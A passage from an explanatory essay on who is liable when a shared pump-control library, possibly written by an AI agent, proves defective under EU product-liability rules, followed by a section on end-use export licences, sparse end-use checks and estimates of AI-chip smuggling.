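| The pump firm supplied the library, and the dairy installed it unchanged | the pump firm |
| A controller maker built the pump firm's library into its controllers | both, and the worker can claim the full sum from either |
| A controller maker built in a library that a volunteer had given away | the controller maker |
| Another firm substantially modified the library, without the pump firm's consent, and supplied it | the firm that modified it, for defects related to its changes |
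| The dairy had an agent write the program for its own use | the dairy, as a manufacturer for its own use |

The last row may become common as plants ask agents for small programs that they once would have bought. Their owners may not realise that this makes them manufacturers. (National rules on workplace accidents may change how an employee's claim proceeds.)

The company that supplies the AI agent is also a manufacturer, but of the agent, so the worker would have to show that the agent itself was defective and that this caused the burn. That takes more steps than showing that the library was defective. To help claimants, the directive lets a court order a firm to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely, the court must presume it, though the firm can try to rebut the presumption. Nobody knows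 yet how courts will treat a flaw that passed from an agent into its output. A proposed directive on AI liability might have settled more of this, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). Other claims depend on contracts and national law.

If an attacker exploits a defect, the manufacturer's liability to the victim stays the same. But if a saboteur sets the target above the rim of the tank, the library may have no defect, and a court would have to decide whether the public is entitled to expect `fill_to` to refuse such a target.

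### Export licences that depend on later use

Under export control, permission to release an item depends on what the recipient will do with it. A firm that wants to ship a controlled item abroad, such as a precision machine tool or an advanced chip, applies to its government for a licence and states who will use the item and for what. The buyer typically signs an undertaking not to resell the item or use it for other purposes. Officials can visit the buyer before shipment to check that it has a plausible need for the item, and afterwards to check that the item is where it should be. A licence approves the pair (a, c), whereas a release gate approves only a. Many countries also require a licence for items that are not on a control list if the exporter knows that the buyer intends to use them in weapons of mass destruction.

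Officials check only a small share of end uses. In the early 2020s the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles most American licences for goods with both civilian and military uses, received roughly 40,000 applications a year and made more than 1,000 end-use checks, or about one for every 30 to 40 applications. Officials choose many checks because something looks suspicious, so the results can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary buyer breaks licence conditions.

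Evasion is even harder to measure. The Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Such a wide range shows how little anyone can observe after a sale, even for expensive hardware with serial numbers.

Export rules also cover designs and software, so a licence can attach conditions to a drawing that a firm sends to one machine shop abroad. However, American rules generally exempt material that is already public. A pump library in an open registry also has no named buyer to sign an undertaking and no address for officials to visit.
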